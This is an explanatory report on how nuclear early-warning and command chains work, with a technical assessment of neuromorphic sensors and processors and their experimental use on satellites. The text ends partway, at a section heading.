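# Neuromorphic Chips, Nuclear Early Warning and Automated Launch Decisions

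## How a missile warning becomes a nuclear decision

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack by satellite and radar before the warheads arrive. It is the first part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States alone has more than 200 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

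Much of this equipment dates from the Cold War, and new kinds of computing are arriving as governments replace it. Neuromorphic chips and sensors imitate features of nervous systems, and compute or report only when something changes. They are candidates for infrared sensing and for processing data aboard satellites. Other forms of artificial intelligence are entering the centres where crews interpret warnings. A few writers have proposed a system that would order retaliation without waiting for a person. A sensor that draws less power raises quite different worries from a machine that can start a war, so each technology should be judged by which part of the warning chain it would affect.

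### Five stages

| Stage | What happens | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Instruments pick up a launch or a missile in flight | Infrared satellites, ground radars |
| Assessment | Crews and software work out whether the signal is a missile, where it is heading and how sure they are | Warning teams in Colorado and Nebraska |
| Advice | Officers and officials tell the leader what is happening and what the options are | An emergency conference by secure line |
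| Decision | The leader orders a strike or does not | The president alone |
| Execution | A command centre turns the order into a coded message; crews check it and launch | The Pentagon command centre, missile and submarine crews |

Neuromorphic sensors belong to the sensing stage. Software that distinguishes real missiles from clutter belongs to the assessment stage, and software that recommends a response belongs to the advice stage. Automated retaliation systems, the best known of which is the Soviet Perimeter system, automate at least part of the decision and execution stages.

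The whole chain must satisfy the always/never rule, as Hays (2026) calls it in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation for the Federation of American Scientists. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* lists accidents, unauthorised access, theft and loss of control under "never". The two demands conflict because an extra lock or countersignature makes an unauthorised launch less likely but a slow or failed response to a genuine order more likely. Hays traces the conflict to the years around 1960, when the first long-range missiles and missile submarines went on alert. The command system then had to be "fail-safe" against accidents and "fail-deadly" against a strike that killed the leadership.

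### What the sensors pick up

The first sign of an attack would almost certainly be the heat of a missile's exhaust. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), an account of presidential launch authority, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) would detect the plume of a large rocket almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and send it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado Springs; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces from Omaha; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

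The plume lasts only for the few minutes that the engines burn. The warhead then coasts through space, small and comparatively cold, and radar tracks it. Five large US radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles. Knight-Boyle estimates that they would detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site. Computers use the radar track to estimate where the missile was launched and where it will land.

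Both kinds of instrument detect only signals that resemble an attack, so somebody has to set the threshold for how close the resemblance must be. The clearest public evidence on how the US military does this comes from a 2011 STRATCOM instruction, partly released under the Freedom of Information Act. Peter Hayes examined it for the Nautilus Institute, a security think tank, in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). (He is not the Peter Hays of the modernisation study.) STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since, but Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

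The instruction divides warning into three tasks:

- Detection picks out a launch against a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites.
- Discrimination works out whether the missile threatens anything the United States cares about.
- Notification passes the result to command centres.

Each task involves a trade-off between performing the task and avoiding false reports. Operators can adjust the balance, but in STRATCOM's words, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

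Operators adjust the threshold for issuing a warning to suit the threat. Short-range missiles in a regional war may leave troops very little time to take cover, so theatre commands want the fastest possible report and accept more false alarms. Warning of an attack on North America, however, has to be unambiguous. Hayes points out that the same satellites and some of the same ground stations serve both purposes. The American warning system's false-alarm rate is therefore partly a matter of policy and depends on who the warning is for.

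### Why the rule calls for two kinds of sensor

The main protection against a false alarm at the sensing and assessment stages is dual phenomenology. It requires sensors that work on different physical principles, in practice infrared and radar, to confirm a warning. Hays describes it as a response to experience, including false warnings of Soviet attack caused by a training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980.

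Glare that triggers a false detection in an infrared sensor produces no radar echo, and a stray radar echo has no hot exhaust for an infrared sensor to detect. A false attack would therefore be confirmed only if both systems erred at the same time and in matching ways. Two infrared satellites viewing the same plume from different angles can locate it more accurately than one, but they do not meet the standard because whatever produces a false plume on one may also do so on the other.

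The instruction that Hayes analysed uses the phrase "dual phenomenology", although Hays says it appears in no unclassified US government document. The instruction uses it as the measure of warning coverage, meaning how well the infrared and radar systems together can detect long-range missiles from land and sea. STRATCOM rates each system green if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area and red if it covers less than 25 per cent. Hays notes that the closure of south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia left the country more exposed to missiles from the south, where radar confirmation of a satellite report might take longer or not come at all.

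It is unclear how binding the dual phenomenology rule is in a crisis, despite its reputation. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays thinks that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and Knight-Boyle adds that a president under severe time pressure could order a launch before the radars had provided any data. The most likely way to reconcile these accounts is that the rule governs how much confidence the warning crews may express but does not restrict what the president can order.

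Even when they work perfectly, infrared sensors and radar can establish only that missiles are coming, not what they carry. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* pairs infrared with sensors that detect nuclear explosions instead of radar, on the grounds that only a detonation at the end of the track shows unambiguously that a missile strike is nuclear. That is surely right, but the confirmation comes only after the warhead has gone off, so any country that plans to launch before impact has to act on an inference about the payload.

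### One warning, step by step

If a satellite detects several plumes from a missile field in Eurasia, warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report the launch to their commanders with an initial statement of confidence. NORAD judges whether North America is under attack. During the Cold War, the United States deliberately kept warning and assessment separate from the command that would carry out a strike.

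A series of conference calls then begins. According to Hays, a threat conference examines the early data. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference works through launch details and responses. An execution conference oversees the transmission of orders. Knight-Boyle, who interviewed the former STRATCOM commander General Robert Kehler and the former Joint Staff official Greg Weaver, describes the same escalation, with more senior people joining as the evidence strengthens and the president joining near the end. If the attack looked massive and came without a preceding crisis, the officer in charge at the Pentagon or the STRATCOM commander would probably bring in the president immediately. The Pentagon centre calls the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects the secure line.

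The advice stage then starts, possibly while aides are hurrying the president into a bunker, a helicopter or a car. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the options. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs may be on the line or unreachable. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference.

A military aide keeps a briefcase, the "football", close to the president at all times. It holds communications equipment and a simplified menu of strike plans that planners and lawyers have prepared in advance. The president may pick one, ask for a different strike or do nothing. STRATCOM can improvise a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds. Nobody else has to agree to the president's decision. To give an order, the president reads a code from a card, the "biscuit". The code only proves the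 president's identity and does not unlock any weapon.

According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon centre could send the launch order in about a minute, as an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters, and crews would receive it seconds later. The crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Five two-person crews share control of each squadron of 50 land-based missiles and launch them by a system of votes. Submarines need about 15 minutes after receiving the order to get their missiles ready.

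### How many minutes

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard timeline for an intercontinental attack. The launch sequence takes at least five of the 30 minutes, leaving at most 25 for everything from the first satellite report to the president's choice. Hays gives a range of 15 to 30 minutes' warning for intercontinental attacks and "only minutes" for submarine-launched missiles. Because he doesn't specify how many minutes, the right-hand column below assumes a submarine-launched missile's flight takes 10 to 15, for illustration.

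| | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact | About 30 min | 10–15 min (assumed) |
| Radar contact | About 10 min after launch | Varies with the submarine's position |
| Launch sequence for land-based missiles | At least 5 min | At least 5 min |
| Left for assessment, advice and decision together | 25 min, or 15 min after radar contact | 5–10 min |

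In the time shown in the bottom row, crews also have to evaluate the data, officers have to find and connect the president, and somebody has to explain the options. If those jobs take half of the 15 minutes that follow radar contact, the president has seven or eight minutes to decide on a nuclear war. If the total warning time is only 15 minutes, the short end of Hays's range, then radar contact at minute ten and a five-minute launch sequence leave no time for a decision. In the submarine case, the president might have a couple of minutes, or might not yet have reached a telephone.

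The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that this haste could lead the president to respond to a false alarm or fail to respond to a real attack. Automating the assessment is attractive because a faster one would help with both dangers. But the speed helps only if the assessment is still right and the president gets the time saved.

### Launching on warning and waiting out the attack

This arithmetic assumes that the missiles must leave before the enemy's arrive, but launching that early is a choice. According to *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), the contingencies for which the US posture is programmed include launching while the enemy's missiles are still in the air and counterattacking after absorbing a nuclear strike.

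Launch on warning means launching on sensor evidence, before any warhead has exploded. Riding out the attack means waiting until it is over and retaliating with what survives. An intermediate option is to launch after the first detonations but before the last.

The term "launch under attack" is used inconsistently. Hays reserves it for the middle option, a launch after the first explosions on US or allied soil, and Russian military experts have commonly understood it the same way. Falcone and colleagues use it for a launch before impact, and the Defense Department has used it as a synonym for "launch on warning." A reader of these texts can easily think that a government waits for proof when it does not. From here on, this report uses "launch on warning" for every launch before the first detonation, whatever the source calls it, and "launch under attack" only in Hays's narrower sense.

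The case for launching on warning rests mainly on missile silos, whose positions an enemy knows. Minuteman missiles can launch within seconds, according to the National Security Archive, so in theory incoming warheads would hit empty silos. Submarines at sea do not have to launch before the warheads arrive, so their 15-minute preparation time does little harm to deterrence. Falcone and colleagues date the formal US posture to 1979 and argue that its rationale has weakened, citing Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulations in which hundreds of silo-based missiles survive a first strike. Successive administrations kept the posture, although declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that it also had critics inside the government, including the White House adviser William Odom.

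Falcone and colleagues want to replace it with what the retired admiral James Winnefeld calls "decide under attack". On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike. The strike would go ahead even if the president died or lost contact, but the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. This removes the worst of the time pressure without giving up retaliation. However, safety would depend on the cancellation getting through, and the proposal's supporters concede that an enemy might defeat it by faking a convincing attack and then cutting communications. They reply that a false attack would leave most channels intact.

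It is unknown which of these options the United States would choose. Hays writes that US plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching under attack and riding out an attack, and that the government deliberately keeps the mixture ambiguous.

### Automation at the sensing stage is old

Computers have been part of this chain from the start. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), begun in the early 1950s, fed radar reports on approaching bombers into large digital computers, which combined them into a single picture for human controllers. Work on the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) began in 1957, and by 1967 its three radar sites, in Alaska, Greenland and England, covered the shortest routes over the pole. Missiles crossed a radar's field of view too quickly to plot by hand, so computers calculated their trajectories and predicted impact.

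From about 1970, the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP) added a form of pattern recognition. Rocket exhausts differ in brightness and in how they change during the burn, and ground stations compared the satellites' readings with the known signatures of missile types. DSP made launch on warning a practical possibility. US officials discussed this possibility in documents from the late 1960s and the 1970s, now held by the National Security Archive, some with approval and others with alarm at what a false warning could do.

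Automation today extends beyond sensing to systems that support the launch decision without making it. Saltini and colleagues describe algorithms that characterise threats and generate alerts when data cross preset thresholds, displays that lay out options for commanders, and software that composes the launch message once a person has decided.

Some of the human checks are also less strict than they sound. In the theatre warning system that Hayes describes, an operator in peacetime must take two actions to send a missile report. In a crisis or war, when a false report would do the most damage, the site commander may reduce that to one, which makes it easier to send a report by accident.

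### Russia and China

All three countries rely on infrared satellites and large radars, though China adopted them much later. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian command system, like the American one, as a vast Cold War inheritance that links hundreds of points on the ground, in the air and in space under one decision-maker. China's system is much simpler and has little old hardware to accommodate, so it can adopt new technology faster and may be more likely to use unfamiliar kinds of computing early. The National Security Archive records that the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning during the Cold War and that Russia kept it afterwards.

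Far less is public about procedure. No Russian or Chinese counterpart to the STRATCOM instruction seems to be available, so outsiders do not know how confident a crew in either country must be before it alerts the leadership, whether either country requires two kinds of sensor, or how many minutes each step gets. The American record is also incomplete, because the released instruction has its measures of effectiveness blacked out and the rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified. Hayes argues that nuclear-armed states should at least share such procedures with one another, since each is endangered by the others' mistakes.

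## What neuromorphic chips and sensors do

The word "neuromorphic" covers both event cameras and neuromorphic processors, which people often confuse with ordinary AI accelerators, which are not neuromorphic. An event camera is an image sensor in which each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes by more than a set amount. A neuromorphic processor is a chip that computes with networks of artificial neurons, which usually exchange brief signals only when there is something to transmit. An ordinary AI accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), carries out enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel, and such chips run most of today's AI.

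A system can have any one of them without the others. In *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications*, Lunghi, Silvestrini and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary colour satellite images through a neuromorphic processor, without an event camera. A GPU can also process event-camera recordings. A proposed "neuromorphic" warning satellite could therefore have an event camera, a neuromorphic processor or both.

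### A neuron that leaks

Most neuromorphic processors run spiking neural networks, whose units send discrete pulses (spikes) over time instead of continuous values at every step. The textbook unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It stores a single number, V, which loosely corresponds to the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. At each time step the neuron keeps a fraction b of V and adds its input I:

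V(t+1) = bV(t) + I

When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to every neuron it connects to, and V drops back to zero.

If b is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the neuron starts at zero, a steady input of 0.3 raises V to 0.3, 0.57, 0.813 and then 1.03, so the neuron fires every fourth step. With an input of 0.6, it fires every second step. An input of 0.09 never makes it fire, because V rises towards 0.9 and levels off, as the tenth of V lost at each step then equals the input. In general, a steady input must be greater than (1 − b) times the threshold, which is 0.1 here, to make the neuron fire.

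The leak also makes the neuron sensitive to timing. Four inputs of 0.3 in a row make it fire, but the same four inputs spaced ten steps apart never raise V above 0.46. In a network, each neuron's input is the sum of the spikes that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of the connection it came through. Training adjusts these weights, which can be negative.

### A pixel that reports only change

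An ordinary camera measures every pixel many times a second, whether or not anything has happened. In an event camera, each pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last report and sends a new one when the current logarithm differs from it by a threshold C. Capogrosso, Bonazzi and Magno (2026), in *Event-Based Vision in Space*, write the condition as

L(now) − L(last event) = pC

where L is the logarithm of brightness and p is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. Each event consists of the pixel's position, the time and the sign.

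With C = 0.2 and natural logarithms, a fivefold rise in brightness increases L by 1.61 and produces eight events, while a 5 per cent rise increases L by 0.049 and produces none. Small changes add up because the pixel compares the current value of L with its value at the last event, not the moment before. Five successive rises of 5 per cent increase L by 0.244, enough for one event.

The logarithm makes the threshold a ratio, in this case a rise of about 22 per cent, so a pixel in deep shade responds to the same proportional change as one in full glare. Capogrosso and colleagues give a dynamic range of more than 120 decibels, which is about a million to one between the brightest and darkest light the sensor can handle, and a timing precision of about a microsecond.

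Cimarelli, Millan-Romera and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor*, trace the idea of such a sensor to Misha Mahowald's doctoral work at the California Institute of Technology between 1986 and 1992. The first general-purpose event camera, with 128 by 128 pixels, followed in 2008. Some later models also produce ordinary greyscale frames, which record the absolute brightness that events leave out.

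After a bright object appears, an event camera produces no further events for it unless it moves or flickers. When everything in a scene changes at once, the camera produces a very large number of events. DARPA, the US military's research agency, says event cameras produce over 100 times less data than conventional sensors in sparse scenes. It considers existing ones unsuitable for cluttered, fast-changing military scenes, so it started the FENCE programme to build an infrared version.

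### Where the energy saving comes from

In a conventional computer the processor and the main memory are separate, and moving numbers between them takes time and energy. *Neuromorphic Computing* (Bersuker, Mason and Jones, 2018), a paper for the Aerospace Corporation's space policy centre, describes this "von Neumann bottleneck" as the problem that neuromorphic chips are designed to solve. The chips have a small memory beside each group of neurons, so the weights are already where they are used.

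A neuron that does not fire also saves energy, because it sends nothing for the neurons connected to it to process. When it does fire, the receiving neuron only has to add a weight to V. A unit in a conventional network has to multiply the weight by a number first, which takes more energy.

Claims about the total energy saving have been generous, with *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) citing reductions of up to a factor of 1,000. But conventional networks can also save energy, mainly by storing their numbers in a few bits (quantisation). *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) objects that researchers often compared spiking networks with unquantised conventional ones.

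Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, made a fairer comparison by pairing each spiking network with a quantised network that had the same structure and weights. A spiking neuron that runs for five steps can fire between zero and five times, so the matching quantised neuron needs three bits to represent the six possible outputs. The quantised neuron does its calculation once, while the spiking neuron has to read and update V at every step and may have to fetch the same weight again at each step in which a spike arrives.

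With five steps and typical neuromorphic hardware, they calculate that the spiking network uses less energy than its non-spiking twin only if its neurons fire in fewer than 5.7 per cent of steps. This threshold ranges from 3.4 to 10.8 per cent if their assumptions about the energy needed to move data are wrong by half. In five-step versions of a standard image-recognition network, the neurons fired in 7 to 10 per cent of steps, and they estimate that the spiking network would use 1.4 to 1.6 times as much energy as its twin. For a spiking version of a language model with seven billion parameters, running for 15 steps, they estimate 3.8 times as much.

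These figures were calculated rather than measured on a chip, and some other assumptions favour spiking networks more. If each active neuron fires only once and the timing of the spike carries the information, the spiking network uses less energy in most of the easier image tests. Still, *STEP* (2025) also found that a spiking version of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, needed more energy in total than a quantised one when memory access was included, although it needed slightly less for computation.

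Idle power can also cancel the energy saving. In work funded by the European Space Agency, Lunghi and colleagues tested a neuromorphic chip called Akida, which drew 911 milliwatts while idle and at most 978 while classifying images. Running the smallest network at full speed, the chip classified about 1,500 images a second and used 0.63 millijoules per image. If it stayed on and received one image a second, it would use roughly 0.9 joules per image, some 1,400 times as much. A warning sensor has to stay on all the time and usually has nothing to detect, so its idle power probably matters more than its energy per image.

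### Four designs

**Loihi 2** is Intel's research chip. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (Pierro, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. The cores work without a shared clock signal and wait for one another only at the end of each time step. Users can program the neurons' behaviour, and a spike can carry a number of up to 32 bits, much more information than the all-or-nothing pulse of a textbook neuron.

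**SpiNNaker2**, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its neurons are software running on 152 small general-purpose processors of the Arm type found in many everyday devices (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026, *The SpiNNaker2 chip*). Each processor also has an accelerator for the multiplications used in conventional neural networks, so the chip can run spiking networks, conventional networks or a mixture. Special circuits route spikes between processors and between chips, which allows the design to grow into very large machines. Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has installed one of these machines to explore uses in nuclear deterrence (Sandia, 2025).

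**Akida** is a commercial chip made by the company BrainChip. *Few-Shot Transfer Learning for Individualized Braking Intent Detection on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports that its first version, the AKD1000, has 80 processing units that can model 1.2 million neurons. The chip can learn while running, but only in the last layer of the network. Lunghi and colleagues note that it does not support leaky neurons and appears to do the whole calculation in one time step. It therefore runs something quite close to an ordinary quantised network that skips zeros.

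**TrueNorth**, which IBM developed under a DARPA programme, is now of historical interest. It had 4,096 cores, a million neurons and more than 250 million connections, and it saved power by running at a slow clock speed. Bersuker and colleagues cite an estimate that it was 340 times as efficient as a GPU, but they also note that connections between its neurons were restricted, that it could not learn efficiently on the chip, and that some processing had to be done elsewhere, which could quickly use up the power it saved.

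### What the measurements compare

Two more papers directly compare neuromorphic chips with conventional hardware. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (Meszaros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) compares Loihi 2 with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU board for robots and similar devices. *NAVIR* (2026) reports tests of Akida attached to a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

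| Chip and task | Who measured | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, recognising spoken digits | Meszaros and colleagues (University of Sussex and Intel) | Jetson Orin Nano, one recording at a time | 200–260 times less energy |
| Loihi 2, recognising spoken digits | Meszaros and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano, 128 recordings at once | About 20 times less energy |
| Loihi 2, removing noise from speech | Pierro and colleagues (Intel and two universities) | Small GPU running an unpruned network | 149 times less energy |
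| SpiNNaker2, conventional 8-bit networks | Scholze and colleagues (the designers) | Published figure for the Jetson Orin Nano | About equal: 2.77 against 2.68 trillion operations per second per watt |
| Akida, speech recognition from video | *NAVIR* | The Raspberry Pi's own processor | 4.9 times less energy |
| Akida, speech recognition from video and sound | *NAVIR* | The Raspberry Pi's own processor | No saving |
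| Akida, classifying satellite images | Lunghi and colleagues | None | 0.63–1.38 millijoules per image |

The first two rows describe the same chip and task. A GPU processing one short recording spends most of its time starting up each small calculation, and it becomes far more efficient when it processes many recordings together. The GPU also used 32-bit numbers, while the chip used 8-bit ones. Meszaros and colleagues expect that 8-bit weights would improve the GPU's performance on large batches about fourfold, which might reduce the ratio from 20 to around five.

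The larger ratio is still a fair comparison for a sensor that watches one stream of data and has to respond at once. Such a sensor cannot wait for 128 samples to accumulate, and the GPU took more than 150 milliseconds to process a batch of that size. Which ratio applies to a satellite depends on whether its processor handles a single stream or can cut each image into many patches and process them together.

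The 149-fold saving reflects both the chip and the pruning of the network. Pierro and colleagues removed most of the connections from the network on Loihi 2 but left the network on the GPU complete. They justify this by pointing out, correctly, that GPUs cannot take advantage of irregular gaps in a network.

Moving data on and off the chip can affect performance as much as the chip's own computation. Meszaros and colleagues preloaded a single recording into Loihi 2's memory and ran it repeatedly, with no live input. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) reports that a driving network took 2.5 milliseconds per frame, compared with 65.4 in Intel's earlier test of the same trained network. Energy use was almost the same in both tests, and the paper attributes the difference in time to overheads in the surrounding system.

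Neuromorphic chips are also not always faster. In *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026), the GPU was much faster in some settings, while Loihi 2 used much less dynamic energy, a measure that excludes what a chip draws when idle. In nuclear warning, saving a few milliseconds in the processor gives a president no useful extra time, because the whole chain takes minutes. Lower power use matters more, since it could let a satellite do more processing on board.

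### Training, accuracy and testing

Engineers train conventional networks with backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. The method needs the output to change smoothly as a weight changes. In a spiking network, a slightly larger weight usually changes nothing until it pushes V over the threshold and the output jumps.

The simplest way round this is to train a conventional network and convert it, as engineers do for Akida. They train the network on an ordinary computer, cut its weights to a few bits, retrain it to recover lost accuracy and convert the result to spikes. Without the retraining, accuracy can fall sharply, and Lunghi and colleagues give the example of a drop from 90 to 30 per cent. In their own three networks, the final loss of accuracy was between 1.3 and 5.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from the reduced precision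 rather than the conversion.

Surrogate-gradient training keeps the spikes but replaces the jump with a smooth curve when calculating the adjustments. Lunghi and colleagues trained 82 networks this way, including conventional ones. The better spiking networks came within about 2.5 percentage points of their conventional counterparts while using an estimated 60 per cent less energy. That estimate is based on the number of operations and excludes idle power. But a spiking network with 11 layers reached only 14 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing, while conventional networks with about ten layers exceeded 98 per cent. In the deeper spiking networks, later layers began firing before earlier ones had passed on most of their information.

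A third method, EventProp, calculates exact slopes when spikes occur and stores the neurons' states only at those moments, which saves a lot of memory. Meszaros and colleagues used it to train the delays between neurons as well as the weights. On a set of 35 spoken commands, the delays raised the accuracy of one type of network from 44.5 to 71.4 per cent. Most training happens on GPUs, although *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes running EventProp on the neuromorphic chip itself.

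Spiking networks can come close to conventional ones on small tasks, but they lag on large ones, and their tools are also behind. Capogrosso and colleagues judge that training methods for spiking networks are still harder to use and less standardised than those of mainstream deep learning. SpiNNaker2's software supports only a limited range of network components. In a test on hand gestures recorded by an event camera, SpiNNaker2 could hold only the first second of each gesture, although the gestures lasted six seconds on average. Its accuracy was 92.0 per cent, against 94.0 per cent for a conventional system using the full gestures. In the *NAVIR* tests, Akida lost its advantage on the larger network because of how BrainChip's software mapped that network onto the chip.

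Testing is the greater worry for a warning system. A neuron that carries V over between steps can respond differently to the same input depending on what came before, so testers have to try sequences of inputs, not just single images. Some conventional networks also have memory, but they usually give the same answer to the same sequence. Scholze and colleagues say that SpiNNaker2's processors can fall out of sync under heavy load, so the chip is not guaranteed to reproduce its results exactly. A mass launch, or a burst of interference resembling one, might produce such a load.

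Documentation is another obstacle. Lunghi and colleagues could not find a clear account of Akida's neuron model and had to guess at parts of it to reproduce its behaviour. Published work on assurance seems scarce, though *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) measures how often adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to cause errors, succeed against Akida. Its timings exclude data transfer between the chip and the host computer, so they understate how long a complete system would take to respond.

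### Brain-like hardware and human judgement

Bersuker and colleagues wrote of the hope that TrueNorth would bring "brain-like capability" to devices with limited power. They also suggested that chips able to learn in real time could help satellites make better decisions with no human in the loop. If chips modelled on the brain reached decisions more as a person does, a neuromorphic warning system might deserve more trust than a conventional one.

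The mathematics of the neuron does not support this idea. Yan and colleagues prove that a spiking neuron has an exact conventional equivalent under certain conditions. The neuron must not leak, it must subtract the threshold when it fires instead of resetting to zero, and its input at each step must be at least zero and below the threshold. The number of spikes then equals the total input divided by the threshold, rounded down. With a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.3 for ten steps, the neuron fires three times, at steps four, seven and ten. A conventional unit multiplies 0.3 by ten and also gets three.

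This proof does not cover leaky neurons and trained delays, which make a network better at recognising patterns in time, but any computer can perform the arithmetic they require. Meszaros and colleagues trained their networks on GPUs and moved them to Loihi 2, where the accuracy of every network with delays was within 2.5 percentage points of the original. SpiNNaker2's neurons are programs on conventional processors, and Akida's networks begin as conventional networks. The skill of these systems comes from their training data and weights, and it changes little when a network moves from one kind of chip to another. An agency that replaced a GPU with a neuromorphic chip running the same network could expect it to use less power and make much the same mistakes.

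People judging a missile warning draw on information that is not in the sensor data. An officer may ask whether there is a political crisis, whether anyone would start a war with so few missiles, or whether the equipment was repaired last week. A network that sorts infrared signals into "missile" and "not missile" has no input for any of this and no category for a warning that makes no sense. Engineers could give a larger system some of that information, but this would mean changing the software and the data, and the system would perform the same on a GPU.

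Learning on the chip may be the most meaningful difference between neuromorphic and conventional chips, since brains also adjust as they work. This learning is currently limited, and Akida, for example, can revise only its output layer. A chip that could learn more would create a problem in a warning system, because its weights could change in orbit and engineers would not have tested the changed version on the ground.

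## Neuromorphic and other AI hardware for early-warning satellites

Several US agencies have paid for neuromorphic sensors and processors that might one day be useful on a warning satellite. All of this hardware is still experimental. The best-documented projects are these:

| Project | Hardware | Where it runs | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FENCE (DARPA) | Infrared event camera | Test in Northern California | Prototype, demonstrated by April 2026 |
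| Falcon Neuro (US Air Force Academy) | Two visible-light event cameras | International Space Station, since 2022 | Experiment |
| TechEdSat-13 (NASA) | Intel's Loihi processor | Small satellite, from January 2022 | Experiment |
| ANTE (Air Force Research Laboratory, AFRL) | Neuromorphic processor | FalconSAT-X satellite, from November 2023 | Applied research |
| Radar contract (AFRL and BrainChip) | Akida processor | Laboratory | Research contract |
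| Braunfels (Sandia) | SpiNNaker2 machine | Laboratory | Research computer |

### DARPA's infrared camera

Missile warning depends on infrared, and FENCE is the only one of these projects to have produced an infrared sensor. In July 2021 DARPA chose teams led by Raytheon, BAE Systems and Northrop Grumman to develop the camera. DARPA (2021) gave a plane crossing a clear blue sky as an example of what existing cameras do well.

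DARPA asked for two layers of electronics to cope with more cluttered scenes. A read-out circuit would collect events from the infrared detector with very little delay, and an attached processor would pick out the relevant ones from their pattern in space and time. Together they had to run on less than 1.5 watts. Raytheon and Northrop Grumman went on to a second phase, with awards of $16.27 million and $8.71 million, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA envisages smarter sensors with FENCE Phase 2 awards*.

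Raytheon (2026) announced in April that its FENCE camera had tracked ground vehicles, aircraft and "live fires" in Northern California. In the announcement, Raytheon does not give distances, detection rates or false-alarm rates, or say whether the camera was on the ground or in an aircraft. It lists battlefield awareness, base protection, missile guidance and surveillance from aircraft and drones as possible uses, but not satellites or missile warning. DARPA also describes FENCE as a sensor for tactical use.

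The test is good evidence that an infrared event camera can follow warm, moving objects outdoors, but much weaker evidence that it could follow a rocket plume from orbit. The plume may be smaller than a pixel and appear against a hemisphere of moving cloud. Raytheon has completed its initial contract and is considering further demonstrations with other kinds of targets.

### Two cameras on the space station

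Event cameras that work in visible light have already spent years in orbit. Cadets and staff at the US Air Force Academy built Falcon Neuro with Western Sydney University, and it has been on the outside of the International Space Station since January 2022. It has two small cameras, each with 240 by 180 pixels. One points down and the other points forward towards the horizon.

The cameras' main job is to record lightning. *Falcon Neuro space-based observations of lightning using event-based sensors* (McHarg, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes 328 recordings, 21 of which contained lightning. The team's software cuts each recording into tenth-of-a-second slices and keeps those with unusually many events. City lights passing underneath also trigger it, so people have to check every slice it keeps. They then compare the remaining flashes with reports from GLD360, a network of radio receivers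 on the ground.

This is a small-scale version of dual phenomenology, in which radio detections are used to check optical ones. In one pass over China, the camera recorded 28 flashes and the radio network only four. McHarg and colleagues think this is partly because the network becomes less sensitive with distance from North America. Accepting only flashes that both systems detected would have excluded 24, most of them probably real. A missile-warning rule that required both satellite and radar detection would also reject real detections where radar coverage is thin, as it may be to the south of the United States.

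Falcon Neuro also shows that a whole system can be much less precise than its sensor. The electronics time each event to a microsecond relative to the others, but a problem with adding GPS time to the data left the absolute time uncertain by one to two seconds. Together with uncertainty about the station's orientation, this made the position of flashes uncertain by about 15 kilometres. That error is harmless in a study of lightning but could matter to a crew trying to identify a missile's launch site.

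AFRL's *Falcon Neuro* describes fast recording as important for detecting missiles and hypersonic vehicles. That is an official hope for the technology, and the lightning results do not test it. AFRL planned to launch a successor, Falcon ODIN, in 2025 with better optics and a more sensitive sensor.

### Neuromorphic processors in orbit

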